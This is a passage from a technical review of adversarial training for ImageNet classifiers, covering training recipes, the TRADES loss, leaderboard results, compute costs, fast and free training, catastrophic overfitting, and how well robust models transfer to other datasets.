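| Convolutional | + heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
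| Convolutional | + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The first change is to start from the weights of a fully trained standard model instead of random weights. The standard model has almost no robustness, but it already classifies clean images well, which helps adversarial training through its difficult early stages. It was trained on the same ImageNet images, so the gain does not come from extra data. Starting from a model trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, brought no further benefit.

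No pretrained standard models existed for the convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues gave the stem random weights, copied the remaining layers from an existing model, and ran 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training.

Heavy augmentation means distorting the training images much more aggressively. RandAugment applies random operations such as rotations and colour shifts, MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. Earlier researchers had found that such augmentation made adversarial training collapse. Singh and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained a ConvNeXt from random weights, but not when they started from a standard model.

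Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rises steadily with either stem, first when training starts from a standard model and again when heavy augmentation is added. The ℓ2 results are less consistent. The convolutional stem leads by 11 points at the baseline, but the two stems tie at 42.4% when both networks start from standard models. Adding heavy augmentation then raises the convolutional version by 5 points and lowers the patch version by 4.

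A researcher who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have chosen heavy augmentation for the patch version without noticing that it reduced ℓ2 robustness. Robustness to other norms thus depends on the rest of the training recipe as well as on the architecture. The usefulness of a model's features for other tasks may also depend on both, but this experiment did not measure it.

Other networks responded differently to the same changes. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, heavy augmentation barely changed accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with 50 epochs of training (39.1% to 39.2%), but accuracy rose to 44.0% with 300 epochs. Among the larger models, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 56.3% under ℓ∞ and 49.4% under ℓ2, while a ViT-B with a convolutional stem reached 54.7% under ℓ∞ and 56.3% under ℓ2.

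Training for a larger perturbation budget no longer has to start from scratch either. Singh and colleagues took models trained at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 71.7% clean accuracy and 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. The 2020 ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 had 54.53% clean accuracy. The networks differ greatly in size, so only part of the improvement comes from the training recipe.

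Testing at a higher image resolution also improved robustness, without retraining. The networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, but ConvNeXt-B's ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3% on images of 256 by 256. This is surprising, because more pixels give an ℓ∞ attack more values to change. A higher resolution weakens an ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget, because the budget is spread over more pixels. When the budget grows in proportion to the image's width, which keeps the allowance per pixel constant, the gains in ℓ2 accuracy are marginal.

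The new recipe includes label smoothing, which could matter for transfer. Kornblith and colleagues identified it as one of the training choices that make standard models' frozen features worse for other tasks. If the same holds for robust models, a 2023 model could be more accurate and more robust than a 2020 one and still be a poorer feature extractor than its accuracy suggests, because of label smoothing rather than the perturbation norm.

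### TRADES: a different loss

Singh and colleagues changed the starting weights, the network and the images, but kept the min-max objective with cross-entropy loss. The best-known alternative objective is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019.

As *VanillaBench* notes, Zhang and colleagues split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error comes from images the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error comes from images it gets right but for which a permitted perturbation can change the answer.

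*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a standard ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so its natural error is 23.5% and its boundary error is 76.5%. The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained at the same budget has 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 36.0% and its boundary error is 29.1%. Adversarial training raised natural error by 12.5 percentage points and lowered boundary error by 47.5.

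Ordinary adversarial training has no separate control over the two parts, because its loss only concerns how well the network classifies the attacked image. TRADES gives each part its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x_i)\,\big\|\,h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. In the second, $h_\theta$ gives the probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, which measures how far the probabilities $q$ are from $p$. The attack searches for the permitted perturbation that changes the network's output most, whether or not the output was correct. The coefficient β sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy and is commonly set to 6 on CIFAR-10.

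Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the clean image and 0.3 on the attacked one. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the attacked image, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. TRADES adds the clean image's loss of 0.51 to a penalty for the change in the output, which is 1.15 with β = 6, for a total of 1.66.

Now suppose that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 on another image, and no permitted attack changes its output. The loss is 1.61 under both methods. In TRADES, all of it comes from the first term, because the second term is zero when the network makes the same wrong prediction with and without an attack.

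The stability term does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the unaltered image, so the gradient there is also zero and gives the attack no direction. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly shifted copy of the image.

The norm enters TRADES only through the limit on $\delta_i$, so the method works with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞. But β, like ε, affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. An ℓ2 model trained with TRADES and an ℓ∞ model trained with the ordinary objective would therefore differ in more than the norm, even if their budgets matched.

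### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench lists 29 downloadable robust ImageNet models, all tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The most robust is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is nearly 25 points higher than that of the 2020 ResNet-50. Another Swin-L, from a February 2023 paper, is second with 59.56%, so the best robust accuracy has barely improved since then. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

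Clean accuracy has also improved. *VanillaBench* reports that the leaderboard's robust ImageNet models averaged 60.25% in 2020 and 77.35% in 2024. Robust models were still, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models of matching design. Only one of the 30 robust models it examined beat its standard counterpart, by 0.39 points.

Leaderboard scores can also be misleading because they may come from more than one network. MixedNUTS, which has the highest clean accuracy of the top models at 81.48%, combines a robust network with a standard one, so it does not provide a single robust network to start transfer from.

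Sources can also report different scores for the same model. *VanillaBench* gives 62.12% robust accuracy for a Swin-L modified with the MeanSparse method, which would put it first. The model list from Croce and colleagues gives 58.92%, which puts it third. They accept results from attacks designed for a particular model when these reduce accuracy more than AutoAttack does, which probably explains the lower figure.

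The largest gain in robust accuracy came from a model outside this list. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best. They trained it in stages, using small images and weak attacks for most of the training to keep the compute manageable.

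Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the usual classification loss does not apply. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP-style model, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. They kept the text network fixed and used it to turn each caption into a vector, then trained the image network to match each image to its own caption and not to the others in the batch. The attack perturbed each image to weaken the match with its caption.

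Their model also improved on the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by 14.2 points against ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points against ℓ1 attacks, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. With enough data and a large enough network, robustness to attacks in other norms seems to increase along with robustness in the training norm.

Synthetic images are another source of training data. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. In its experiments, oscillating losses led to adversarial overfitting, where a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. Part of the paper covers how to prevent this.

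Much of the field still works at a smaller scale. *Generalist++*, also from 2025, ran its ImageNet experiments on ResNet-50 and its double-width version, with three attack steps. It said large-scale adversarial training remains rare because it requires so much computation. It tested robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, while Singh and colleagues tested at 2, about eight times as much. ImageNet has no standard ℓ2 budget comparable to 4/255 for ℓ∞, so ℓ2 scores from different papers often cannot be compared.

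### Which robust models are public

The main public collections differ sharply in which norms they cover.

| Collection | ImageNet models trained with ℓ2 | ImageNet models trained with ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at normal width, ResNet-50 at two and four times the width, budgets from 0.01 to 5; six other networks at 3 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and double-width ResNet-50, budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255 |
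| Singh and colleagues | none | ConvNeXt and vision transformers at 4/255, some also at 8/255 |
| RobustBench | none | 29 models at 4/255, including some from the two collections above |

RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard covers only CIFAR-10. The models on it were trained on small images in ten classes, so they are no substitute for an ImageNet source model.

Almost all recent large robust models are trained under ℓ∞. Singh and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because it was the most popular and best-studied setting, and later groups have a further reason to choose it when a leaderboard ranks ImageNet models only under ℓ∞. Studies that reuse robust models therefore tend to use ℓ∞ models too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used four main models trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 17 additional models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking.

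An off-the-shelf ℓ2 source model will therefore probably date from 2020 or earlier. The most accurate ℓ2 network that Salman and colleagues trained at a budget of 3 is a ResNet-50 of four times the normal width, with 69.67% clean accuracy. The best single ℓ∞ network in RobustBench's top five has 78.92%. If the ℓ∞ network transfers better, its architecture, augmentation or longer training could explain the difference as easily as its norm. A fair test of the norms has to be limited to the three networks that Salman and colleagues trained under both norms.

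For practical use, the norm a model was trained with may matter less. Someone who needs resistance to ℓ2 attacks is probably better off with the ℓ∞-trained ViT-B of Singh and colleagues, which withstands them better than the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 that Croce and Hein tested.

Anyone who wants a modern network trained with ℓ2 attacks will have to do at least some of the training themselves. Continuing from a public ℓ∞ model seems to take much less compute than starting over. Singh and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget in only 25 epochs, and Croce and Hein turned an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 into a good ℓ∞ model in a single epoch. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 may be just as quick, but the converted model would have learned most of its features under ℓ∞ attacks, so it would be weak evidence for the effects of ℓ2 training alone.

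## The compute cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute as standard training because the attack has to run on every batch of images. This limits how many norms and perturbation budgets researchers can compare. Some methods need less compute, but researchers have developed and tested most of them only under ℓ∞.

### Counting passes

In each training pass, the network computes its loss on a batch of images and then works backward to find the gradients. Standard training takes one pass per weight update. PGD adds one pass per attack step, because every step needs a new gradient. PGD(k) therefore takes k+1 passes per update, and about k+1 times as much compute as standard training for the same number of epochs. The factor is 4 with the three attack steps that Salman and colleagues used, and 21 with PGD(20).

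The compute needed for PGD(k) training grows in proportion to the number of passes, so PGD(20) takes 21 times as much compute as standard training, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude more. Utrera and colleagues mistakenly describe PGD(k) training as "k orders of magnitude" more expensive, which would mean that PGD(20) takes 10^20 times as much.

Measured training times are slightly lower than the pass count implies. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) reports 780 minutes for standard training of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD(7), which is 6.9 times as long, compared with 8 times as many passes. On CIFAR-100, PGD(2) took 2.5 times as long as standard training, compared with 3 times as many passes. This is probably because an attack step needs only the gradient for the image, so the software can skip the gradients for the weights.

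Early adversarial training on ImageNet needed large clusters. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one team trained with 10 attack steps on 53 GPUs, using 11 times the compute of standard training, and another trained with 30 steps on 128 GPUs, using 31 times the compute. More recently, *Generalist++* cut the attack from 10 steps to 3 in its ImageNet runs to save compute. This reduced each weight update from 11 passes to 4, although it also doubled the number of epochs.

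### What a comparison of norms costs

Salman and colleagues trained fourteen robust ResNet-50 models, nine with ℓ2 budgets and five with ℓ∞ budgets. Each model took four times the compute of a standard run, so the full set took as much compute as 56 standard runs. A single robust model needs the compute of only four, so most of the compute goes to the search over norms and budgets.

A standard-length ResNet-50 run took Shafahi and colleagues about 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. At that speed, 56 runs would take almost four months. With PGD(20), training the same fourteen models would take as long as 294 standard runs, or about 20 months. Newer GPUs are much faster, but they speed up standard and adversarial training by about the same factor.

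Training only one ℓ2 model and one ℓ∞ model would take less compute, equal to eight standard runs. But if one of them transferred better, the cause might be poorly matched perturbation budgets rather than the norm. Training the whole set with three random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance, would take as much compute as 168 standard runs.

Choosing between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ barely changes the compute needed to train a single model. Once the gradient is known, either kind of attack step takes only a few operations per pixel value, while a pass through ResNet-50 takes billions in total. When Croce and Hein adapted robust models to new norms in 2021, an ImageNet epoch with five attack steps took about 6 hours under either norm. Training takes longer if a norm's attack needs more steps; their ℓ1 epoch took 20 hours because it used 15 steps to find strong enough perturbations.

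### Free adversarial training

A backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together. PGD training uses only one of them at a time. Shafahi and colleagues use both, in a method they call "free" adversarial training:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and make one pass, keeping both gradients.
2. Adjust the weights, and move each value of the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Clip the result to the budget.
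3. Repeat this on the same batch until it has had m passes.
4. Move to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in standard training. With m = 4, for example, it runs 23 epochs instead of 92 and makes four updates per batch in each epoch. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, about as long as standard training, and robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for PGD(7).

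The saving comes with two drawbacks. Each perturbation step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, so the attack is always slightly out of date. Each image also appears on fewer separate occasions during training. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, raising m from 2 to 4 increased robust accuracy from 36% to 43% but lowered clean accuracy from 71% to 64%. Raising m to 8 lowered both, to 40% and 58%.

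PGD(2) still gave a better ResNet-50 at 4/255, by about 4 points in both clean and robust accuracy, but it took 3.5 times as long to train. A larger network can make up most of the difference. ResNet-152 with free training slightly exceeded the PGD(2) ResNet-50 in clean accuracy and came within half a point of it in robust accuracy, in about 70% of the training time. However, the larger network would need more compute to run after training.

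Shafahi and colleagues ran these experiments under ℓ∞, but the method does not require that norm. Replacing the sign step and the clipping with their ℓ2 versions would not change the number of passes.

### Fast single-step training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. Their one important change was to start from a random perturbation. For each image, they set every value of the perturbation to a random number between −ε and ε, took one ℓ∞ step of size 1.25ε, clipped the perturbation back to that range and updated the weights. This takes two passes per update, so an epoch takes twice as much compute as a standard one.

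They made up for this by training for only 15 epochs. They raised the learning rate and then lowered it, which lets a network learn in fewer epochs, and used smaller images in the early epochs. They also used mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. All the models below are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Method | Hardware | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trained by |
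|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(2) | four P100 | 173.9 | 64.1% | 36.3% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Free, m = 4 | four P100 | 50.3 | 60.2% | 31.8% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Free, m = 4 | four RTX 2080 Ti | 52.2 | 60.4% | 31.1% | Wong and colleagues |
| Fast | four RTX 2080 Ti | 12.1 | 55.5% | 30.2% | Wong and colleagues |

Mixed precision explains part of the gap between 52.2 and 12.1 hours, since it would cut free training to 38.8 hours. Almost all of the rest comes from the number of passes. Free training makes 92 passes and the 12.1-hour run makes 30 (15 epochs at two passes each), a factor of about three, which is nearly the same as the ratio of 38.8 to 12.1 hours.

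Most of the fast method's speedup came from changes other than its weaker attack. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the shorter schedule and mixed precision, PGD(7) needed 17.5 minutes and the fast method needed 6.3. The original PGD(7) recipe, which used a different network, had taken 83 hours. In a longer run of 69 minutes, PGD(7) reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while the best fast model reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

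For transfer, the loss of clean accuracy may matter more than the loss of robustness. The fast ImageNet model is almost as robust as the free one but 5 points less accurate on clean images. It is also 8 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at the same perturbation budget. Anyone comparing a fast ℓ∞ model with a fully trained ℓ2 model could easily mistake the effect of a short schedule for an effect of the norm.

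### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training sometimes fails suddenly. The network's accuracy against PGD drops to zero, even on the training images, while its clean accuracy remains high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the usual explanation. The network lowers its training loss without becoming robust, by distorting its loss surface so that the gradient at the image no longer points toward a harmful perturbation. The single-step attack then fails, so training appears to be going well. An attack with several steps still succeeds because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

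The failure depends heavily on the starting point and the step size. The table gives results from Wong and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The third column gives the typical ℓ2 length of the perturbation as a share of the longest the budget permits. The starting point and step size determine this share, provided no gradient entry is exactly zero.

| Starting point | Step size | Perturbation length | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
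|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ε | 100% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | ε | 82% | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 1.25ε | 89% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 2ε | 100% | 86.1% | 0.0% |

A step of 2ε removes the effect of the random start. Wherever a pixel's perturbation starts between −ε and ε, the step moves it to the limit or beyond, and clipping then sets it to exactly −ε or ε. Both failed runs therefore trained only on perturbations that changed every pixel value by the full ε.

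Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training needs perturbations from all parts of the ball, not only its corners. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that shorter perturbations help because a single step treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over short distances. The table fits both explanations. But the same paper found that the random start works less well at larger budgets, giving 22.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.7% for PGD(10). The starting points are just as varied relative to that budget, so this result fits the length explanation better.

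The random start may also only delay the failure. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A practical safeguard is to run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when robust accuracy falls. This prevented the collapse in the two failed runs in the table, but they reached only about 39% and 40% robust accuracy and 71% clean accuracy.

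All of these experiments used ℓ∞, so they do not show whether ℓ2 training runs the same risk. An ℓ2 budget of 3 limits perturbations to half the length of the longest ones within 4/255, which should make the straight-line approximation safer. However, the random start would not shorten ℓ2 perturbations. In 150,528 dimensions, a random point in the ℓ2 ball almost always lies close to the surface and nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a step of size ε along the gradient leaves the ball, and the projection returns the perturbation to full length. A researcher who uses single-step ℓ2 training should therefore test the model against PGD before trusting it.

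### Short fine-tuning from one norm to another

Adapting a robust model takes less compute than training one. An epoch with five attack steps takes as much compute as six standard epochs, while 90 epochs with three steps take as much as 360. Croce and Hein converted a ResNet-50 from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ in a single five-step epoch, and converted XCiT-S, a transformer, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 in the same way. The transformer's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.4% against ℓ2 attacks and fell from 41.7% to 35.9% against ℓ∞ attacks, while its clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

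Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) makes a model robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. It runs one attack per batch, either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ but never ℓ2, and is more likely to pick the one that currently fools the network more often. The obvious alternative, running all three attacks on every batch and training on the strongest, takes about three times as long.

This can work for a geometric reason. A linear classifier has a flat boundary between classes. If the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls around an image both lie on the same side of that boundary, so does every line segment between them. These segments fill a region that contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about √(ε₁ε∞), where ε₁ and ε∞ are the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets. For the ImageNet budgets of 255 and 4/255, the radius is about 2, the ℓ2 budget that Croce and Hein used for testing. Deep networks are not linear, but the experiments agree with the prediction.

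| ResNet-50 | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 255 | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + one epoch of E-AT | 58.0% | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| Trained on ℓ2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| + one epoch of E-AT | 56.7% | 26.7% | 41.0% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

After one epoch, the two models have almost the same robustness, whichever norm they were first trained with. But the starting model has to be robust. On CIFAR-10, E-AT gave much poorer results when it started from a standard model, even with 15 epochs.

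In principle, this could produce models for many norms and perturbation budgets with little compute. Training one robust ResNet-50 in full and then converting it to the other thirteen settings, with one epoch each, would take about as much compute as five standard runs, instead of 56. Large changes in budget would probably need more than one epoch. More seriously, converted models are weak evidence about the effects of the norm alone.

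### Staged training for very large models

Wang and colleagues trained their billion-weight transformer in stages, a method they call AdvXL. By default, the network trains first on images of 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then for a much shorter time on images of 224 by 224 with a three-step attack. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and the smaller images have a quarter as many, so processing them takes about a quarter of the compute.

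On ImageNet, the first stage lasts 200 epochs and the second lasts 20. Based on the number of passes, the first stage takes about as much compute as 100 standard epochs at full size, because each update requires two passes that each use a quarter of the compute of a full-size pass. The second stage takes about as much as 80 standard epochs. Training for 200 epochs at full size with three attack steps would take as much compute as 800 standard epochs, more than four times the total for both stages.

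Wang and colleagues tested each shortcut on ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Using small images in the first stage lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Reducing the attack steps in that stage from three to one halved its compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Removing the second stage had a much larger effect, lowering robust accuracy to 39.3%, though this was still high enough to show that 200 epochs of one-step training had not caused catastrophic overfitting.

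The largest model used even smaller images at first, 84 by 84 pixels, with two attack steps. Its training took about 12 times as much compute as the previous record holder, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts. Wang and colleagues say training at this scale takes thousands of GPU-days, so even with the shortcuts it is beyond most research groups.

### How robustness grows with compute

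Between the smallest and largest models in AdvXL's scaling experiments, compute rose 77-fold and robust accuracy rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, or about 2.5 points per doubling. This is only an average, because the researchers increased model size, dataset size and training time together. On ImageNet's 1.28 million images, replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added only 0.2 points. With the roughly 13 million images of ImageNet-21k and a longer schedule, the same replacement added 2.2 points. Larger models thus seem to need more data to become more robust.

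Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) developed the first scaling laws for adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These are formulas that predict robustness from model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images, and they reveal inefficiencies in how earlier researchers used compute. The laws apply to CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, so they don't establish how best to allocate compute on ImageNet, or whether ℓ2 training scales differently.

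*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger text classifiers needed less adversarial training, relative to their pretraining compute, to reach a set level of robustness. But attacks on text do not use ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets, so the result is at most weak evidence about image models.

### How strong an attack transfer needs

A source model may not need to be as robust as possible. If weak attacks produce equally useful features, much of the computation in adversarial training is unnecessary. Utrera and colleagues tested this with three ResNet-50 source models, all with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

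| Training perturbation | Passes per adjustment | ImageNet clean accuracy | Transfer compared with a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(20) | 21 | 57.90% | largest improvement |
| PGD(1) | 2 | 60.29% | slightly smaller improvement |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 74.02% | smallest improvement |

The order was the same on all six target datasets. PGD(1) gave nearly the full benefit with less than a tenth of the compute per epoch, so the three attack steps that Salman and colleagues used are probably enough for transfer.

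Training with random noise also improved transfer, which is more surprising. This training added a random value to each pixel value and kept the total perturbation within the budget. To a first approximation, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by only 1/√d as much as an ℓ2 attack of the same length, where d is the number of pixel values. At ImageNet size, that is about 1/388. The improvement suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on altered images of any kind, although the attacks helped considerably more than the noise.

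Utrera and colleagues downloaded the PGD(20) model and trained the other two themselves, so the training recipes for PGD(20) and PGD(1) may differ in more than the attack. The PGD(1) attack also started from zero and took a step of twice the budget, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting under ℓ∞. They do not report the PGD(1) model's robust accuracy, so it might be a robust model that took little compute to train, or a model that lost its robustness and transferred well anyway. These two possibilities would suggest very different explanations for why robust models transfer well. The experiment also covers only one norm and one budget, so it does not show that one step is enough under ℓ∞.

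### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Only the source model needs adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues point out that adapting a robust model to a target task takes the same compute as adapting a standard one, since the networks are the same size and ordinary fine-tuning generates no adversarial examples. They fine-tuned 14,400 models from four downloaded source models.

Training a robust ResNet-50 with three attack steps requires about 346 million more image passes than training a standard one (90 epochs, 1.28 million images and three additional passes each). In one of Utrera and colleagues' settings, fine-tuning used 3,200 images for 150 epochs, or 480,000 image passes. If a group reuses its robust model for 1,000 such tasks, the extra training amounts to 346,000 passes per task, fewer than the fine-tuning itself. A group that downloads the model doesn't have to run any of these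 extra passes.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes a commercial version of this argument, in which a large developer could pay for adversarial pretraining once and recover the cost by licensing the model. The paper addresses robustness on the new task, which is harder to obtain than clean accuracy. If achieving it requires running attacks during fine-tuning, the k+1 factor in compute applies again to every task. Users who want only clean accuracy don't need those attacks, and can choose between public ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models of the same architecture purely by how well they transfer.

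## Transfer from robust and standard models compared

Robust source models usually transfer at least as well as standard ones, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the target images. The advantage is large for low-resolution images, especially when few are available for training. For ordinary photographs it is small, and it nearly disappears when researchers retrain the whole network. Most of the evidence comes from two 2020 studies, one by Salman and colleagues and the other by Utrera and colleagues.

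### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues compared the standard model with all nine ℓ2-robust models for ResNet-18 and for ResNet-50 at normal, double and quadruple width. The 12 target datasets have 10 to 500 classes and 2,040 to 75,750 training images. Some cover narrow subjects, such as aircraft models, bird species (Birdsnap), cars, flowers, dishes and pet breeds. Others cover textures (DTD), scenes (SUN397) or everyday objects (the Caltech and CIFAR datasets).

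Training on each target dataset lasted 150 epochs, with a starting learning rate of 0.01 or 0.001. In the fixed-feature experiments, Salman and colleagues froze the source model's weights but let its batch-normalization statistics adapt to the target images. The network uses these running averages to rescale its layers' outputs, so the features could still shift a little.

The main comparison for each dataset is between the best standard model and the best robust one. Salman and colleagues chose the network, the learning rate and (for robust models) the perturbation budget using one set of random seeds, then measured accuracy over ten runs with new seeds. Using new seeds keeps lucky runs during selection from inflating the results.

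| Dataset | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Gain | Full network: standard | Full network: robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | +5.72 | 86.19% | 86.26% | +0.07 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | +2.35 | 75.90% | 76.41% | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | +14.21 | 97.72% | 98.70% | +0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | +21.08 | 86.20% | 89.22% | +3.02 |
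| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | +2.53 | 94.85% | 95.67% | +0.82 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | +2.29 | 86.54% | 87.92% | +1.38 |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | +6.81 | 91.37% | 91.37% | 0.00 |
| DTD | 70.32% | 70.38% | +0.06 | 76.11% | 77.05% | +0.94 |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | +0.22 | 97.13% | 96.94% | −0.19 |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | +3.59 | 88.61% | 89.10% | +0.49 |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | +0.16 | 94.43% | 94.36% | −0.07 |
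| SUN397 | 56.02% | 58.80% | +2.78 | 63.90% | 64.97% | +1.07 |

The average gain is 5.2 percentage points with fixed features and 0.8 with full-network transfer. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total fixed-feature gain, and without them the average falls to 2.7 points. A small gain can still matter when accuracy is already high. On CIFAR-10, full-network transfer from a robust model cuts the error rate from 2.28% to 1.30%, a reduction of more than 40%.

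With full-network transfer, robust and standard models are effectively tied on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a blog post about the same experiments, gives slightly different figures from the paper. Robust models lead on Flowers and Pets in the post, but standard models lead on both in the paper. The post also shows standard models ahead on Aircraft and Cars. Differences this small are probably noise.

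### The widest network

Comparing the best robust network with the best standard one on each dataset usually means comparing networks of different sizes. In the detailed fixed-feature results, the quadruple-width ResNet-50 is the best robust model on all 12 datasets but the best standard model on only two. On the other ten, the best standard model is a smaller network.

This would be fair if standard networks stopped benefiting from width, but the standard quadruple-width network looks abnormally weak compared with the model trained with the smallest budget. That ℓ2 budget, 0.01, is so small that the model is almost a standard one.

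| Network | Change in ImageNet accuracy, ε = 0 to 0.01 | Change on CIFAR-100, fixed features | Average change on 12 datasets, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.11 | −0.66 | −0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | +2.12 | +0.80 |
| ResNet-50, double width | +0.28 | −0.62 | −0.97 |
| ResNet-50, quadruple width | +0.11 | +15.20 | +4.75 |

The widest network rises from 57.68% to 72.88% on CIFAR-100, while the double-width network gets slightly worse. Such a tiny amount of robustness seems unlikely to help one network so much and the next widest not at all. More likely, something else about the training of the standard quadruple-width model differed or went wrong. That would fit Kornblith and colleagues' finding that frozen features are sensitive to training settings. They also found that fine-tuning reduces this effect, and with full-network transfer the widest network's gain on CIFAR-100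 is only 2.7 points instead of 15.2. Still, Salman and colleagues describe one training procedure for all their models, so the cause is unknown.

Among the three networks other than the quadruple-width one, the best robust model beats the best standard one by 13.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.5 on CIFAR-100 with fixed features, almost the same as with all four. But the average gain on the other ten datasets falls from 2.7 points to 0.8, and standard models win on Flowers and SUN397. Even this comparison favours the robust models, because it takes the best of 27 robust results and the best of only three standard ones, without new seeds to correct for luck.

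The results for ResNet-50 alone show a similar split. Its best robust version gains 15.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.5 on CIFAR-100. It gains 4.6 points on Aircraft and between 2 and 3 on Cars, Caltech-101 and DTD, but less than 1 on the remaining six. With full-network transfer, the ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 0.05 averages 0.1 points below the standard model on the ten higher-resolution datasets, and the one trained at 0.5 averages 0.6 points below.

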